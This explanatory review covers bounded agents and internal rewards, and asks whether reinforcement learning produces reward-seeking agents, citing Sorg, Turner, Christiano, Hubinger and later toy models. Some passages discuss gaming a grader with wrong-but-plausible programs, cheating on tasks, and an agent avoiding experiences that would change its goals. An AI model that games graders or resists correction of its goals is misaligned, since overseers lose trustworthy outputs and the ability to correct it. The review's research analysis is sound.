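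A badly chosen internal reward can make an agent behave worse. Sorg describes a simulated cyclist that rode in circles because it received a bonus for riding towards its destination but no penalty for riding away from it. Designers can avoid this by using only bonuses of a form that provably doesn't change the best policy for an unlimited agent. But Sorg finds that for some limited agents, even the best bonus of this form is worse than another internal reward.

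### Counting the cost of the search

These results exclude the computation used to find the internal rewards. Sorg and colleagues found them by simulating the agent with many different weights. Later methods search more efficiently. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, calculate how small changes to an agent's reward function would affect its fitness, and update the function accordingly. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjust the internal reward while the agent is running.

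Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, asked whether searching for an internal reward is worth the computing time it takes. They split the agent into an actor that plans and a critic that uses part of the computing time to look for an internal reward that makes the actor earn more of the designer's reward. They compared this agent with one that spends all its time planning for the designer's reward.

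In a small foraging grid, the split agent did better when it had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, planning further ahead for the designer's reward worked better. When the planner used a more efficient search method in a larger grid, the threshold was about 8 milliseconds. When the planner also had to learn how that grid worked, the split agent did better at every setting tested, partly because its internal rewards rewarded exploration.

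In a game where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, no single internal reward helped much. The critic had to choose a different one depending on the situation, in effect giving the planner a series of subgoals. This worked when the planner had less than about 4 milliseconds per decision, but failed when it also had to learn how the game worked.

The split agent also did better at the board game Othello. At the largest setting, the critic nearly doubled the time per move, but the split agent still won more often than an ordinary planner with the same computing time. This comparison may favour the split agent, because its critic learned over 30,000 games against the same opponent, while the ordinary planner had no comparable way to learn between games.

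### Why evolution would reward intermediate goals

Economists have reached a similar conclusion about evolved creatures. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why people want food and sex if evolution selects only for successful descendants. They show that a creature that fully understood how its actions affect its number of descendants would do best to care only about that number. But that understanding is hard to evolve. Evolution can produce a taste for carrots by favouring creatures that like them a little more, much more easily than it can produce a brain that knows what vitamin A does for the body.

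In their model, a creature can accept or reject an opportunity, such as a chance to eat. It succeeds with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It estimates both probabilities from noisy signals, using the same rule for each, and δ is its estimate of p minus its estimate of q. Success is worth 1 to the creature, and accepting is worth a further y, which represents a taste for the act itself. It therefore accepts if y + δ > 0. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best y satisfies

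E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0.

So accepting and rejecting should be equally good on average when the creature is undecided. A taste of zero is best only if the two options are equally good on average when the creature's two estimates are equal.

In one of their examples, q is always 1/3, but the creature's signal about it is noise, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The creature sees p exactly, and p is also equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. When its two estimates are equal, p averages 1/2, so accepting is better by 1/6 on average. When its estimate of p minus its estimate of q is δ, the average advantage of accepting is 1/6 + δ/2. This is zero when δ = −1/3, so the best taste is y = 1/3.

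The taste raises this creature's success rate from 50 to 52.5 per cent. A creature that knew q would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time, so the taste makes up for almost half of what this creature loses by not knowing q.

The best taste for an act corrects the creature's mistakes in close decisions, so it need not match the act's average value. Samuelson and Swinkels describe a creature that overrates accepting on average but underrates it when the decision is close. Evolution should still push this creature to accept more often.

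A preference can also depend on what is in sight. A hunter may judge the dangers of a particular trip fairly well but be bad at judging whether he can safely skip a meal, since famines are hard to predict. A strong liking for steak would make him eat when he should, but also hunt when it is too dangerous. If he only moderately likes steak but hates leaving one uneaten, he will eat the steak in front of him without taking foolish risks to get one. *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) makes a related argument about why people overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose.

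Animals seem to have built-in rewards for things other than food and reproduction. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues cite findings that hungry rats sometimes explore unfamiliar places instead of eating, and that monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Children start exploring very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food.

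The best internal reward also depends on the environment. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) reports that simulated creatures evolved smaller rewards for movement when food was scarcer and its location changed from time to time.

### Do the results carry over to trained networks?

In the foraging experiments, an outer search compared internal rewards by how much of the designer's reward each produced over thousands of steps. Natural selection does something similar over generations. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a network's policy directly, without a separate setting for its goal, so the experiments don't show that a trained network with tight limits will pursue something other than reward. Training could still act as an outer search if the network learned to plan towards a goal of its own, but whether gradient training produces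 such goals is an empirical question.

Sorg and colleagues also assumed that the agent has a goal. They built their agents to maximise some reward and varied what that reward was. They didn't compare these agents with ones that follow simple rules, like the lamp-follower, so their results can't show whether a limited agent should have a goal at all.

The best foraging agents didn't abandon the designer's reward either. Their internal rewards all gave eating a positive weight, and the other terms helped them reach food despite their limits. This complicates the lamp test. If the worms began to appear in a new part of the grid, a bird that likes to do what it hasn't done recently would probably find them, even though food is only a small part of its goal. The bird that pursues only the designer's reward might keep checking the old place because its model is poor. So if an agent finds reward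 in new places, that is weak evidence that reward is its main goal.

The advantage of a different goal also shrinks as the limits relax. It disappeared when the agent could plan eight steps ahead in the first experiment, and at about 0.22 milliseconds per decision in Bratman and colleagues' small grid. With more computing, a network might likewise gain nothing by pursuing anything but the designer's reward. But eight steps were enough in the first experiment only because its grid has nine cells. Sorg argues that the real world is too large for an agent to model or learn exactly. If so, even a very capable agent may remain in the intermediate range, where a different goal helps most.

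## Does a wider variety of tasks favour general reward-pursuit?

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, which could be a heuristic or a general habit of predicting reward. Task variety may affect which one it produces. A network that trains only in rooms with a lamp can do well by following the lamp. If it also has to solve mazes, write sonnets and repair programs, relying on heuristics would require a different one for each task. A general habit of predicting reward might work for all of them.

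### Does training for reward produce agents that seek it?

Some learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest expected reward, but *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that this doesn't mean enough training must produce an agent that seeks reward. One of these algorithms, value iteration, estimates the value of every state and repeatedly uses those estimates to update the values of the states that lead there. If drugs on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, a person who learned this way would eventually cross the world to take them. But convergence is guaranteed only if the learner takes every state and action into account. A real agent that tried every action would soon die, so it has to leave many sources of reward unexplored.

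Turner argues instead that training an agent with reward need not make it seek reward. Suppose a robot gets reward for putting litter in a bin. While it does so, its network is processing information about litter, bins and the position of its arm, so training strengthens rules that connect these things. If the network isn't making calculations about reward, training can't strengthen them. If the robot later discovers a button that triggers the reward, it won't necessarily be inclined to press it. Turner has since limited the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without learning a model of the environment. He has also withdrawn the general claim that reward strengthens the computations that came before it.

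One objection is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If the robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects all do equally well.

Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. This is a stricter test than reward-pursuit, because an agent that chooses actions for their predicted reward could still fail it if it also cared about the task. Turner expects generally intelligent agents to have some weaker interest in reward, but doubts it will be their main motive.

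In a comment on Turner's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to earn more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts the network, should then favour such choices. The argument depends on reward being an imperfect measure of the task. Suppose an agent writes programs for a grader, receives a reward of 1 for each program the grader accepts, and can write a correct one 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise it can write a wrong program that looks right, and the grader accepts half of these. An agent that only tries to write correct programs earns 0.8 on average, while one that writes whatever the grader will accept earns 0.9.

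This assumes that predicting the grader takes no time or capacity. If it takes enough of either to reduce the second agent's reward by 0.15, that agent gets only 0.75 and the simpler one is better. Christiano acknowledges that a complicated mixture of heuristics may be faster or simpler than pursuing reward explicitly. For an agent with tight limits, that advantage may outweigh the benefit of predicting the grader.

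Other researchers in the discussion asked what happens if reward and the task coincide at first. Steve Byrnes suggested that the agent might then come to want completed tasks, reward, or both. If it wants completed tasks by the time it understands its own training, it might avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible if reward always differs a little from any other target. An agent that people rate could then almost always get slightly more reward by working out which action they would rate highest. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but pointed out that other training pressures, such as regularisation, can favour a policy with slightly lower reward.

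Turner thinks task variety could matter. If the tasks are varied enough, all of them may strengthen reasoning about reward, while each task strengthens its own rules only in its own context. But he adds that the same training selects equally strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

These arguments have not produced agreement. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, considers a hypothetical future system that trains on games, mathematics, coding and computer use. The main argument that it would pursue reward is Christiano's: whenever another goal leads to a lower score, training changes the agent to focus more on its score. Kokotajlo lists several replies. Such conflicts may be too rare to matter in a finite amount of training, and most people aren't obsessed with whatever reinforces their own behaviour. He put the chance that reward would feature prominently in the system's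 goals at 50 per cent, while two colleagues put it at 5 and 20 per cent. For goals that merely correlate with reward in training, the three estimates were 50, 80 and 50 per cent. (An agent can have several goals, so the figures need not add up to 100.)

### Variety, compression and search

Task variety more clearly affects whether an agent searches for good actions than whether it searches for reward. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when training will produce a network that is itself an "optimizer", meaning a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally.

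Training can do the work of finding good actions in advance by tuning the network's rules, or it can produce a network that does this work when it acts. Hubinger and colleagues measure both kinds of work in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose training can supply P bits in total and there are N environments, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search costs f(x) bits of training. Training spreads the rest over the N environments, so the best amount of search is

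x\* = argmax [(P − f(x))/N + x].

One more bit of search helps in whichever environment the agent finds itself. A bit of tuning helps in only one environment, so raising performance by one bit everywhere takes N bits of tuning. More search is therefore worthwhile as long as another bit of it costs less than N bits of training. For illustration, let P = 10,000 and f(x) = x²:

| Environments | Bits of search | Bits of tuning per environment | Total per environment |
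|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 187.5 | 212.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 200 or more | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With ten environments, nearly all the work goes into fixed rules, while with 200, all of it goes into building a network that searches. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, including that each environment needs a completely distinct policy and that learning to search takes the same amount of work however many environments there are.

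A shortage of storage can have the same effect even when the tasks don't vary. If a maze is long and complicated, a list of every turn takes more space than a general program for finding a way through mazes. Training that strongly favours short programs might then produce an agent that can solve any maze, even if it has seen only one. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect penalties on program length to favour search and penalties on running time to discourage it, which fits the earlier comparison of storage and computation.

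Even when search would be best, training in small steps may not find it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a large part of the search procedure may have to be in place before reward starts to rise.

A network that searches may also search for the wrong thing, like the lamp-follower that plans its route. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, an agent earns reward for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so the agent might learn to look for red objects instead of doors.

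More variety can remove such cues. If the doors come in every colour, "find something red" no longer works, but "find a door" still does. Separating doors from reward requires environments that reward other things, such as lifting a box or answering a question. As the list grows, fewer simple targets fit all the environments. Pursuing reward fits all of them by definition, but "do what the instructions ask" may too. Only environments where following the instructions and earning reward require different actions can separate those two, so adding a thousand mazes with accurate instructions and a perfect grader would not help.

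### A break-even calculation

Some invented figures illustrate how variety and limited capacity combine. Suppose a heuristic uses 30 units of capacity and works in only one environment. A general reward-pursuer uses 1,000 units to predict reward and choose actions, plus 5 units for the details of each environment. Each agent gets a reward of 1 in every environment it can handle and 0 in the rest.

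For N environments, heuristics cost 30N and general pursuit costs 1,000 + 5N. The two are equal when 25N = 1,000, so they break even at 40 environments, where each costs 1,200 units. With fewer environments, heuristics are the cheaper way to earn full reward. With 100 environments, the result depends on how much capacity the agent has:

| Capacity | Environments covered by heuristics | Environments covered by general pursuit |
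|---|---|---|
| 900 | 30 | 0 |
| 1,100 | 36 | 20 |
| 1,200 | 40 | 40 |
| 1,500 | 50 | 100 |
| 2,400 | 80 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 100 |

Below 1,200 units of capacity, heuristics generally cover more environments, because general pursuit uses up most or all of the capacity before it earns any reward. Between 1,200 and 3,000 units, general pursuit covers more. From 3,000 units, both earn full reward. A tighter limit can therefore favour either kind of agent. Cutting capacity from 3,000 to 1,500 units makes general pursuit better, and cutting it again to 1,100 makes heuristics better. Adding environments widens the range in which general pursuit covers more. With 1,000 environments, that range runs from 1,200 to 30,000 units.

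The result is fragile, though, because it depends on how many environments each heuristic works in. Suppose each works in five instead of one. Heuristics then need 6 units per environment, and the break-even point moves from 40 environments to 1,000. With 100 environments, heuristics earn full reward with 600 units, while general pursuit still needs 1,500, so the middle range disappears. If each heuristic works in six environments, general pursuit never catches up, however many environments there are. General pursuit is therefore favoured only when the environments differ enough in the rules they require, and a hundred rooms with the same green lamp count as one environment.

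The calculation also leaves out agents that plan towards something other than reward. Suppose an agent that works out what the instructions ask for needs 900 units plus 5 per environment. If following the instructions always earns the reward, this agent needs 100 fewer units than the reward-pursuer for any number of environments. Variety then favours a general method other than reward-pursuit.

### When both earn the same

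If two kinds of agent earn the same reward, some other factor must determine which one training produces. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that rival theories of what AI systems will want share the same justification, which is that an agent with the proposed motivations would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours.

The research group Geodesic simulated a common form of training in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) and found that the outcome depends on where training starts. Each update strengthens an option in proportion to how often the agent tries it and how far its reward exceeds the average. If two options earn the same, the one that is more common at the start gets the larger boost, so the agent tries it even more often and it eventually dominates. When each update uses only a small sample of attempts, a few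 lucky draws early on can also decide the outcome.

The options can be two ways of thinking that lead to the same action. One agent may help a user because it wants to help, and another because it expects a reward for helping. Both motives lead to the same reward in training, so whichever is more common at the start tends to take over, even if the two would lead to different behaviour in a new situation.

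Even when one strategy earns more than another, the agent's initial behaviour can affect which one it follows for some time. In another simulation, honest attempts at a task earn 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the agent first learns to work honestly and switches to cheating only after much more training. Geodesic considers only a single task, so the effect of training on many tasks remains open.

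### How many environments does reward-seeking need?

*Physics of RL* (2026) describes a toy model with many tasks. Its author divides an agent's attempts into two kinds. In a reward-seeking attempt, the agent reasons about how to earn reward and acts on that reasoning. In all other attempts, it relies on what the author calls local skill. If p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt in some environment, the expected reward there is

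p × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − p) × (local skill),

where each skill is the average reward for attempts of that kind. Suppose p is 0.01, reward-seeking skill is 0.6 and local skill is 0.4. The agent earns 0.402 on average, and training raises p because reward-seeking attempts do better.

But training also improves both skills, and each improves faster the more often the agent uses it. Since 99 per cent of attempts use local skill, local skill may catch up before p has risen much. Reward-seeking then loses its advantage, and p stops rising. In a single environment, reward-seeking can still become dominant if it starts with higher skill and local skill improves slowly. It can also become dominant without starting ahead if reward-seeking skill has a much higher "learnability", meaning that it improves much faster with practice.

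When an agent learns in several environments, what it learns in one can transfer to another. If reasoning about reward helped it to write programs, it may become more inclined to reason about reward in mazes, and better at it. Its local skills may transfer too. If the inclination and skill to reason about reward transfer well but local skills hardly transfer, each new environment speeds up the learning of reward-seeking without speeding up the learning of local skills. The critical number of environments is the smallest number at which reward-seeking prevails over local skills.

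The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the higher this critical number. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relationship is roughly a straight line. A simplified calculation with Geodesic's update rule shows why. While p is small, each update strengthens reward-seeking in proportion to p, and the effect of this on p is again proportional to p. So p grows at a rate of about

K × p² × (skill gap), with K = 1 + c(N − 1),

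where the skill gap is the advantage of reward-seeking, N is the number of environments, and c is the share of each update that carries over to another environment. Let G be the total of the skill gap over the time it takes local skill to catch up. Reward-seeking takes off only if KG is greater than 1 divided by the starting value of p.

Suppose G = 2 and c = 0.1. If 1 per cent of attempts are reward-seeking at the start, K must exceed 50, which takes about 490 environments. If 0.1 per cent are, K must exceed 500, which takes about 5,000. So if reward-seeking is ten times rarer at the start, about ten times as many environments are needed.

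*Physics of RL* also simulates different environments, with less transfer between less similar ones. As the starting probability fell, the critical number rose in much the same way as before. These simulations assume that reward-seeking gives a higher skill on average and transfers at least as well as local skills, which builds in much of the conclusion.

The author acknowledges that several other assumptions are strong. Every attempt counts as either reward-seeking or not. Both skills can eventually reach the same perfect score, effects from different environments add up, and the agent trains on all the environments at once. The last assumption is that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the agent when it does think about reward. This probably makes reward-seeking seem harder to learn than it is, because an agent that has learned to program could use that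 skill whatever its reason for programming.

For an agent with limits, the model's most important omission is the effort needed to learn each skill. One commenter wanted it included and argued that it could count for or against reward-seeking. If reward-seeking works in every environment and local skills don't, it reaches the same performance with much less learning, so it should win even if it is very rare at first. But reward-seeking may depend on the local skill in each environment. An agent that knows exactly what a chess grader rewards still has to play good chess. In that case, learning to seek reward takes extra effort, and the agent may do better to put that effort into chess.

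These two cases correspond to different figures in the break-even calculation. The figure of 5 units per environment assumes that a general reward-pursuer needs few local skills. If it needed the full 30 units of local skill as well as its own 1,000, it would never break even. The toy model doesn't show which figure is realistic, because its agents have unlimited capacity. The toy model also leaves out penalties on long reasoning, which would disadvantage an agent that thinks about the grader before every action.

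The same commenter pointed out that a skill such as arithmetic can help with many tasks without having anything to do with reward. The author also writes that much of the argument would apply to other patterns of thought that help in enough environments, such as seeking power. So the model gives a reason to expect varied training to produce general habits, but reward-seeking is only one of several such habits it could produce. Another commenter thought that motives tied to a particular context might make the best strategies easier to notice and learn, which would favour local skill.

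One proposal is to test the model with small experiments on language models. Researchers would first train a model to reason about reward some of the time, in environments where this helps. They would then measure how far the habit spreads to other environments, and whether it needs less of a head start as the number of environments grows. The proposal is a response to reasoning about reward that has already appeared in trained models, since those cases alone can't show whether variety caused it.

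### What an agent must know to handle many goals

Christiano's argument starts from an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of distant goals must have something like such an understanding, however its designers built or trained it.

In this setting, the agent can see the full state of an environment with finitely many states. It can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals, such as "fetch the key, then open the door", or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

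In this theorem, an agent is "bounded" if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ = 0.2 and the best policy would succeed 90 per cent of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. Unlike Russell and Subramanian's use of the term, this definition places no limit on the agent's memory or computing time.

Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues show how to work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

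√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

They do this by giving the agent a series of either-or goals and watching which option it chooses. Suppose pulling a lever opens a hatch with some unknown probability. We ask the agent to make one of two things happen: the hatch opens at most k times in 50 pulls, or it opens more than k times. The agent must commit to one at the start. A competent agent picks the second option if k is small and the first if k is large. If it switches at about k = 15, the hatch must open on roughly 30 per cent of pulls. We can work out this probability from the agent's choices even if nothing in its design looks like a model.

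For a transition with a probability of one half, the formula gives these limits:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |

An agent that often fails must still encode a transition's probability, P, accurately if its goals are deep enough. For example, an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 501 must encode P as accurately as a perfect agent at depth 51. The limit on error is looser, relative to P, for rare transitions. If P is 0.01, a perfect agent at depth 51 may be wrong by up to 0.02, twice P. A limited agent can therefore save capacity by ignoring rare transitions.

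Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

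The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals all concern only the next state. Such an agent just has to know which action is most likely to reach the goal. Suppose it knows that pulling a lever is more likely to open a hatch than pushing it. It will pull whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.02 and 0.01. Richens and colleagues prove that one can learn nothing about the size of the probabilities from even a perfect policy for such goals. So even a large number of tasks does not require a world model if each ends after a single step.

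The theorem also implies that a network too small to hold an accurate model of its environment can't do well on all deep goals in it, however it is trained. It can still do well on a narrower set. The proof requires the agent to handle only about n fairly simple goals, but they have to be the right ones. A hundred variations on one task might reveal very little about the rest of the environment.

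A world model would give an agent part of what it needs to pursue reward. The agent could predict the results of its actions and, if the reward mechanism is part of the environment it has learned about, what triggers that mechanism. But the environments in the theorem contain no reward, and the goals come from outside the agent. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, and that the agent need not use it for planning. If the agent does plan, it may still be aiming for the lamp rather than the food.

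## When should a limited agent keep learning while it acts?

An agent may be too small to store a good policy for its whole environment, but it acts in only one part at a time. If it stays in each part long enough to learn, it can fit its limited capacity to that part and refit it after moving on. It can then do better than the best fixed policy of the same size, even if the environment's rules never change.

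### One number for twenty cells

A tracking agent keeps learning as it acts, adjusting its solution to recent experience, while a converging agent settles on whatever works best on average. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) gives examples where tracking is useful even though the world does not change, contrary to a common assumption.

In the simplest one, an agent wanders around a ring of 20 cells, ten black ones followed by ten white ones. At each step, it either moves at random to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is and looks at the colour. Before each look, it predicts the probability of black. It can't sense its position, and it stores only one number, w, which gives the prediction

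y = 1/(1 + e^(−w)).

After each look, the agent adds α(z − y) to w, where z is 1 for black and 0 for white. The step size α sets how far one look can move the prediction. The agent's loss is the negative natural log of the probability it gave to the colour it then saw.

A converging agent gradually reduces α to zero. Half the cells are black, so it ends up always predicting 0.5, the best constant prediction, with a loss of 0.69 per look. Now suppose α stays at 4 and w starts at 0. If the agent sees black, w rises to 2 and the prediction to 0.88. If it sees black again, its loss is 0.13 and the prediction rises to 0.92. If its next look is in the white half, its loss is 2.6, but the prediction falls to 0.23, so its loss on a second white cell is only 0.26.

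Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, reports the loss for the best step size tested. The last column, calculated from the probabilities of the random walk, is for a fixed rule with one bit of memory:

| Share of steps spent looking | Best α | Constant prediction | Tracking | One-bit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

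Tracking works here because the colour rarely changes between looks, a property Koop calls temporal coherence. Temporal coherence is especially high when the agent looks often, because the agent doesn't move when it looks. If it looks 80 per cent of the time, four looks in five repeat the previous one.

The step size α also matters. If α is tiny, the prediction barely moves from 0.5. With α = 64, seeing one black cell raises w from 0 to 32, and an unexpected white cell then produces a loss of 32. When the agent rarely looked, Koop reduced the loss further by shrinking w at every step, so that the prediction drifted back towards 0.5 as the last observation became outdated.

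The one-bit rule never learns. It stores the last colour the agent saw and predicts that colour with a fixed confidence of 98, 94 or 87 per cent, depending on how often the agent looks. It does at least as well as tracking, so tracking beats a constant prediction because w also serves as a memory. But someone has to know in advance what the one-bit rule should remember and how quickly that information goes out of date. A tracking agent needs only a suitable α, which Koop shows it can also learn.

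### Learning one game at a time

Sutton and colleagues also tested tracking on a 5×5 board in Go, a game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Their programs estimated the chance of winning from small patterns of stones, each with a learned weight. The converging program learned its weights from 250,000 games against itself. The tracking program started each game with random weights and, before every move, played 10,000 games against itself from the current position. A game is usually decided within 25 moves, so the tracking program usually played no more practice games than its opponent.

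| Largest pattern | Weights | Games won by tracking | Training per game, tracking | Training, converging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 75 | 62.5% | 3.5 min | 10.1 min |
| 2×2 | 1,371 | 80.5% | 5.7 min | 13.8 min |
| 3×3 | 178,518 | 86.5% | 9.1 min | 22.2 min |

With 1×1 patterns, a single weight has to represent the value of a stone in the centre across all possible games. The centre is usually a good place to play, so the converging program gives it a high weight. But in one position that Koop describes, Black wins only by playing near the corner, where the stone makes a group safe from capture. The converging program plays in the centre and loses, while the tracking program learns the value of the corner in that game.

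The training times favour tracking because they cover a single game. Sutton and colleagues retrained the converging program for each game so that it wouldn't get stuck with one poor set of weights. If it had kept its weights, it would have used less total computation than the tracking program by the third game. Tracking in Go also resembles planning, since the program must know the rules and have time to practise before it moves.

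An agent can divide its capacity between what it learns in advance and what it learns while acting. Silver built a Go program with long-term weights learned in advance and short-term weights learned during each game. It won 32 per cent of games against the weakest setting of GnuGo, an open-source Go program. With only short-term weights it won 18 per cent, and with only long-term weights it won 5 per cent.

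### A world that stays bigger than the agent

On the ring, one more bit of memory removes the need for tracking. In 2024, Javed and Sutton proposed that in many real problems no such addition is enough, an idea they call the big world hypothesis. In an earlier talk, summarised by the Alberta AI institute Amii (2023), Javed described the world as orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Even with unlimited data, the agent can't represent the best policy. Javed concluded that algorithms that learn continually and need little computation are promising. Faster computers won't necessarily remove this limit, because more computing power also lets agents sense the world in finer detail, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

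To study big worlds, researchers usually limit the agent's storage, network size, computing time or energy. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) objects that such limits can be arbitrary. A cap on the information an agent retains is also hard to measure or enforce except in simple cases. Any cap also prevents researchers from studying what happens as agents grow, even though larger models have been a major source of progress in machine learning.

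They propose putting the agent inside its environment instead. The environment could be, for example, Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours, yet patterns of cells can carry out any computation. The agent could therefore be a finite patch of the grid, with some cells holding its inputs, others its outputs, and the rest its internal state, such as the parameters of a network. The grid's ordinary rules would then update the agent's internal state and produce its actions.

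Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent faces a POMDP with infinitely many states if the outside world can affect the patch only through its inputs. An agent with 20 internal cells has at most 2²⁰ internal states, or about a million. Adding cells raises this limit, but the agent is still a finite part of an infinite grid, so its capacity is bounded even if nobody imposes a cap.

### An objective that requires learning

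Lewandowski and colleagues give such an agent an objective that they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past).

Here K(future) is the length of the shortest program that prints the agent's future inputs and outputs, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can read the past inputs and outputs. A high score requires complicated behaviour that the past makes predictable. An agent that always does the same thing scores almost nothing, because a short program can print its future without reading the past. Acting at random also scores almost nothing, because the past doesn't help to predict what the agent will do.

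No algorithm can compute K in general, so in practice the agent learns to predict its own future observations and actions. Its score is how much lower its prediction error is when it keeps learning than when its predictor is frozen. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent maximising this score is limited by its capacity and would do worse if it stopped learning. They take both conditions from Kumar (2024), *The Need for a Big World Simulator*.

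The second condition follows almost directly from the choice of objective, because once the predictor stops learning, the two errors are equal and the score is zero. This doesn't show that an agent has to keep learning to maximise some other reward. Even the original definition doesn't always require learning. An agent that endlessly repeated the same thousand random digits would score highly, because the digits are complicated but the past contains all of them.

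In experiments by Lewandowski and colleagues, the agent observed only its own actions, with no outside environment or external reward. Its policy network was scored on choosing actions that a predictor would get right if it kept learning but wrong if it were frozen. They compared a deep network of ReLU units with a deep linear network, whose layers only multiply and add. The ReLU network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network maintained its score by producing a slowly changing wave, which a linear predictor could follow only if it kept learning.

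Making the linear network wider helped a little, and making it deeper helped a lot. Extra linear layers don't let a network compute new functions, since a chain of linear steps is linear, but Lewandowski and colleagues explain that the extra layers let the network change its function more quickly. So two networks can have the same policy class but differ in how well they adapt. The researchers speculate that an agent with high interactivity could also learn to earn reward, but they didn't test this.

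### What continual learning costs

Larger networks may have less to gain from tracking. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that large networks are converging on a shared model of reality. If that is right, an agent trained in a good enough simulation should cope with the real world without further learning. The strong chess network that plays without search also keeps the same weights in every game. In the Go experiments, tracking's advantage grew with the number of weights, but even the largest program was tiny by current standards. Koop suggests that the smallest set of patterns may have been too crude to let even the tracking program find the best moves.

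Tracking also makes an agent forget. This hardly matters on the ring, because the agent can relearn the colour in one look. In a more complex world, relearning takes longer. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 0.7 per step in any building with a fixed policy. If it refits itself to each building, it earns 0.5 per step for the first 100 steps, while it learns, and 0.9 after that. Refitting is then worthwhile only if the robot stays for more than 200 steps. It could store what it learned about each building, but that would use capacity it is already short of.

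A network that has trained for a long time can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Lewandowski and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the collapse of their ReLU network and cite earlier evidence that linear methods avoid the problem. But a linear network can't represent many of the rules that a ReLU network can, so choosing one to avoid loss of plasticity might widen the representation gap.

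### Adapting with fixed weights

An agent can also adapt without changing its weights. In 2016, Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues separately trained recurrent networks on many related tasks. These networks pass an internal state from one step to the next, and at each step they received their last action and reward along with the new observation. After training, the networks could learn a new task with their weights fixed, because their internal state carried information about their past actions and rewards. Researchers now call this in-context reinforcement learning.

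Suppose an episode consists of ten pulls on two levers. One lever, chosen at random at the start of each episode, always pays 1, and the other always pays 0. An agent that can't observe its rewards earns 5 on average, whatever it does. An agent that can observe them can earn 9.5 on average by repeating a pull that paid and switching after one that didn't. Its rule stays fixed and only the agent state changes, as with the one-bit rule on the ring.

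Language models might do something similar with the text in their prompts. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model a numerical score after each answer, then asked again with all its earlier answers and scores in the prompt. The answers improved as the prompt grew, even when the same model supplied the scores. Song and colleagues conclude that language models can optimise a reward without changing their weights.

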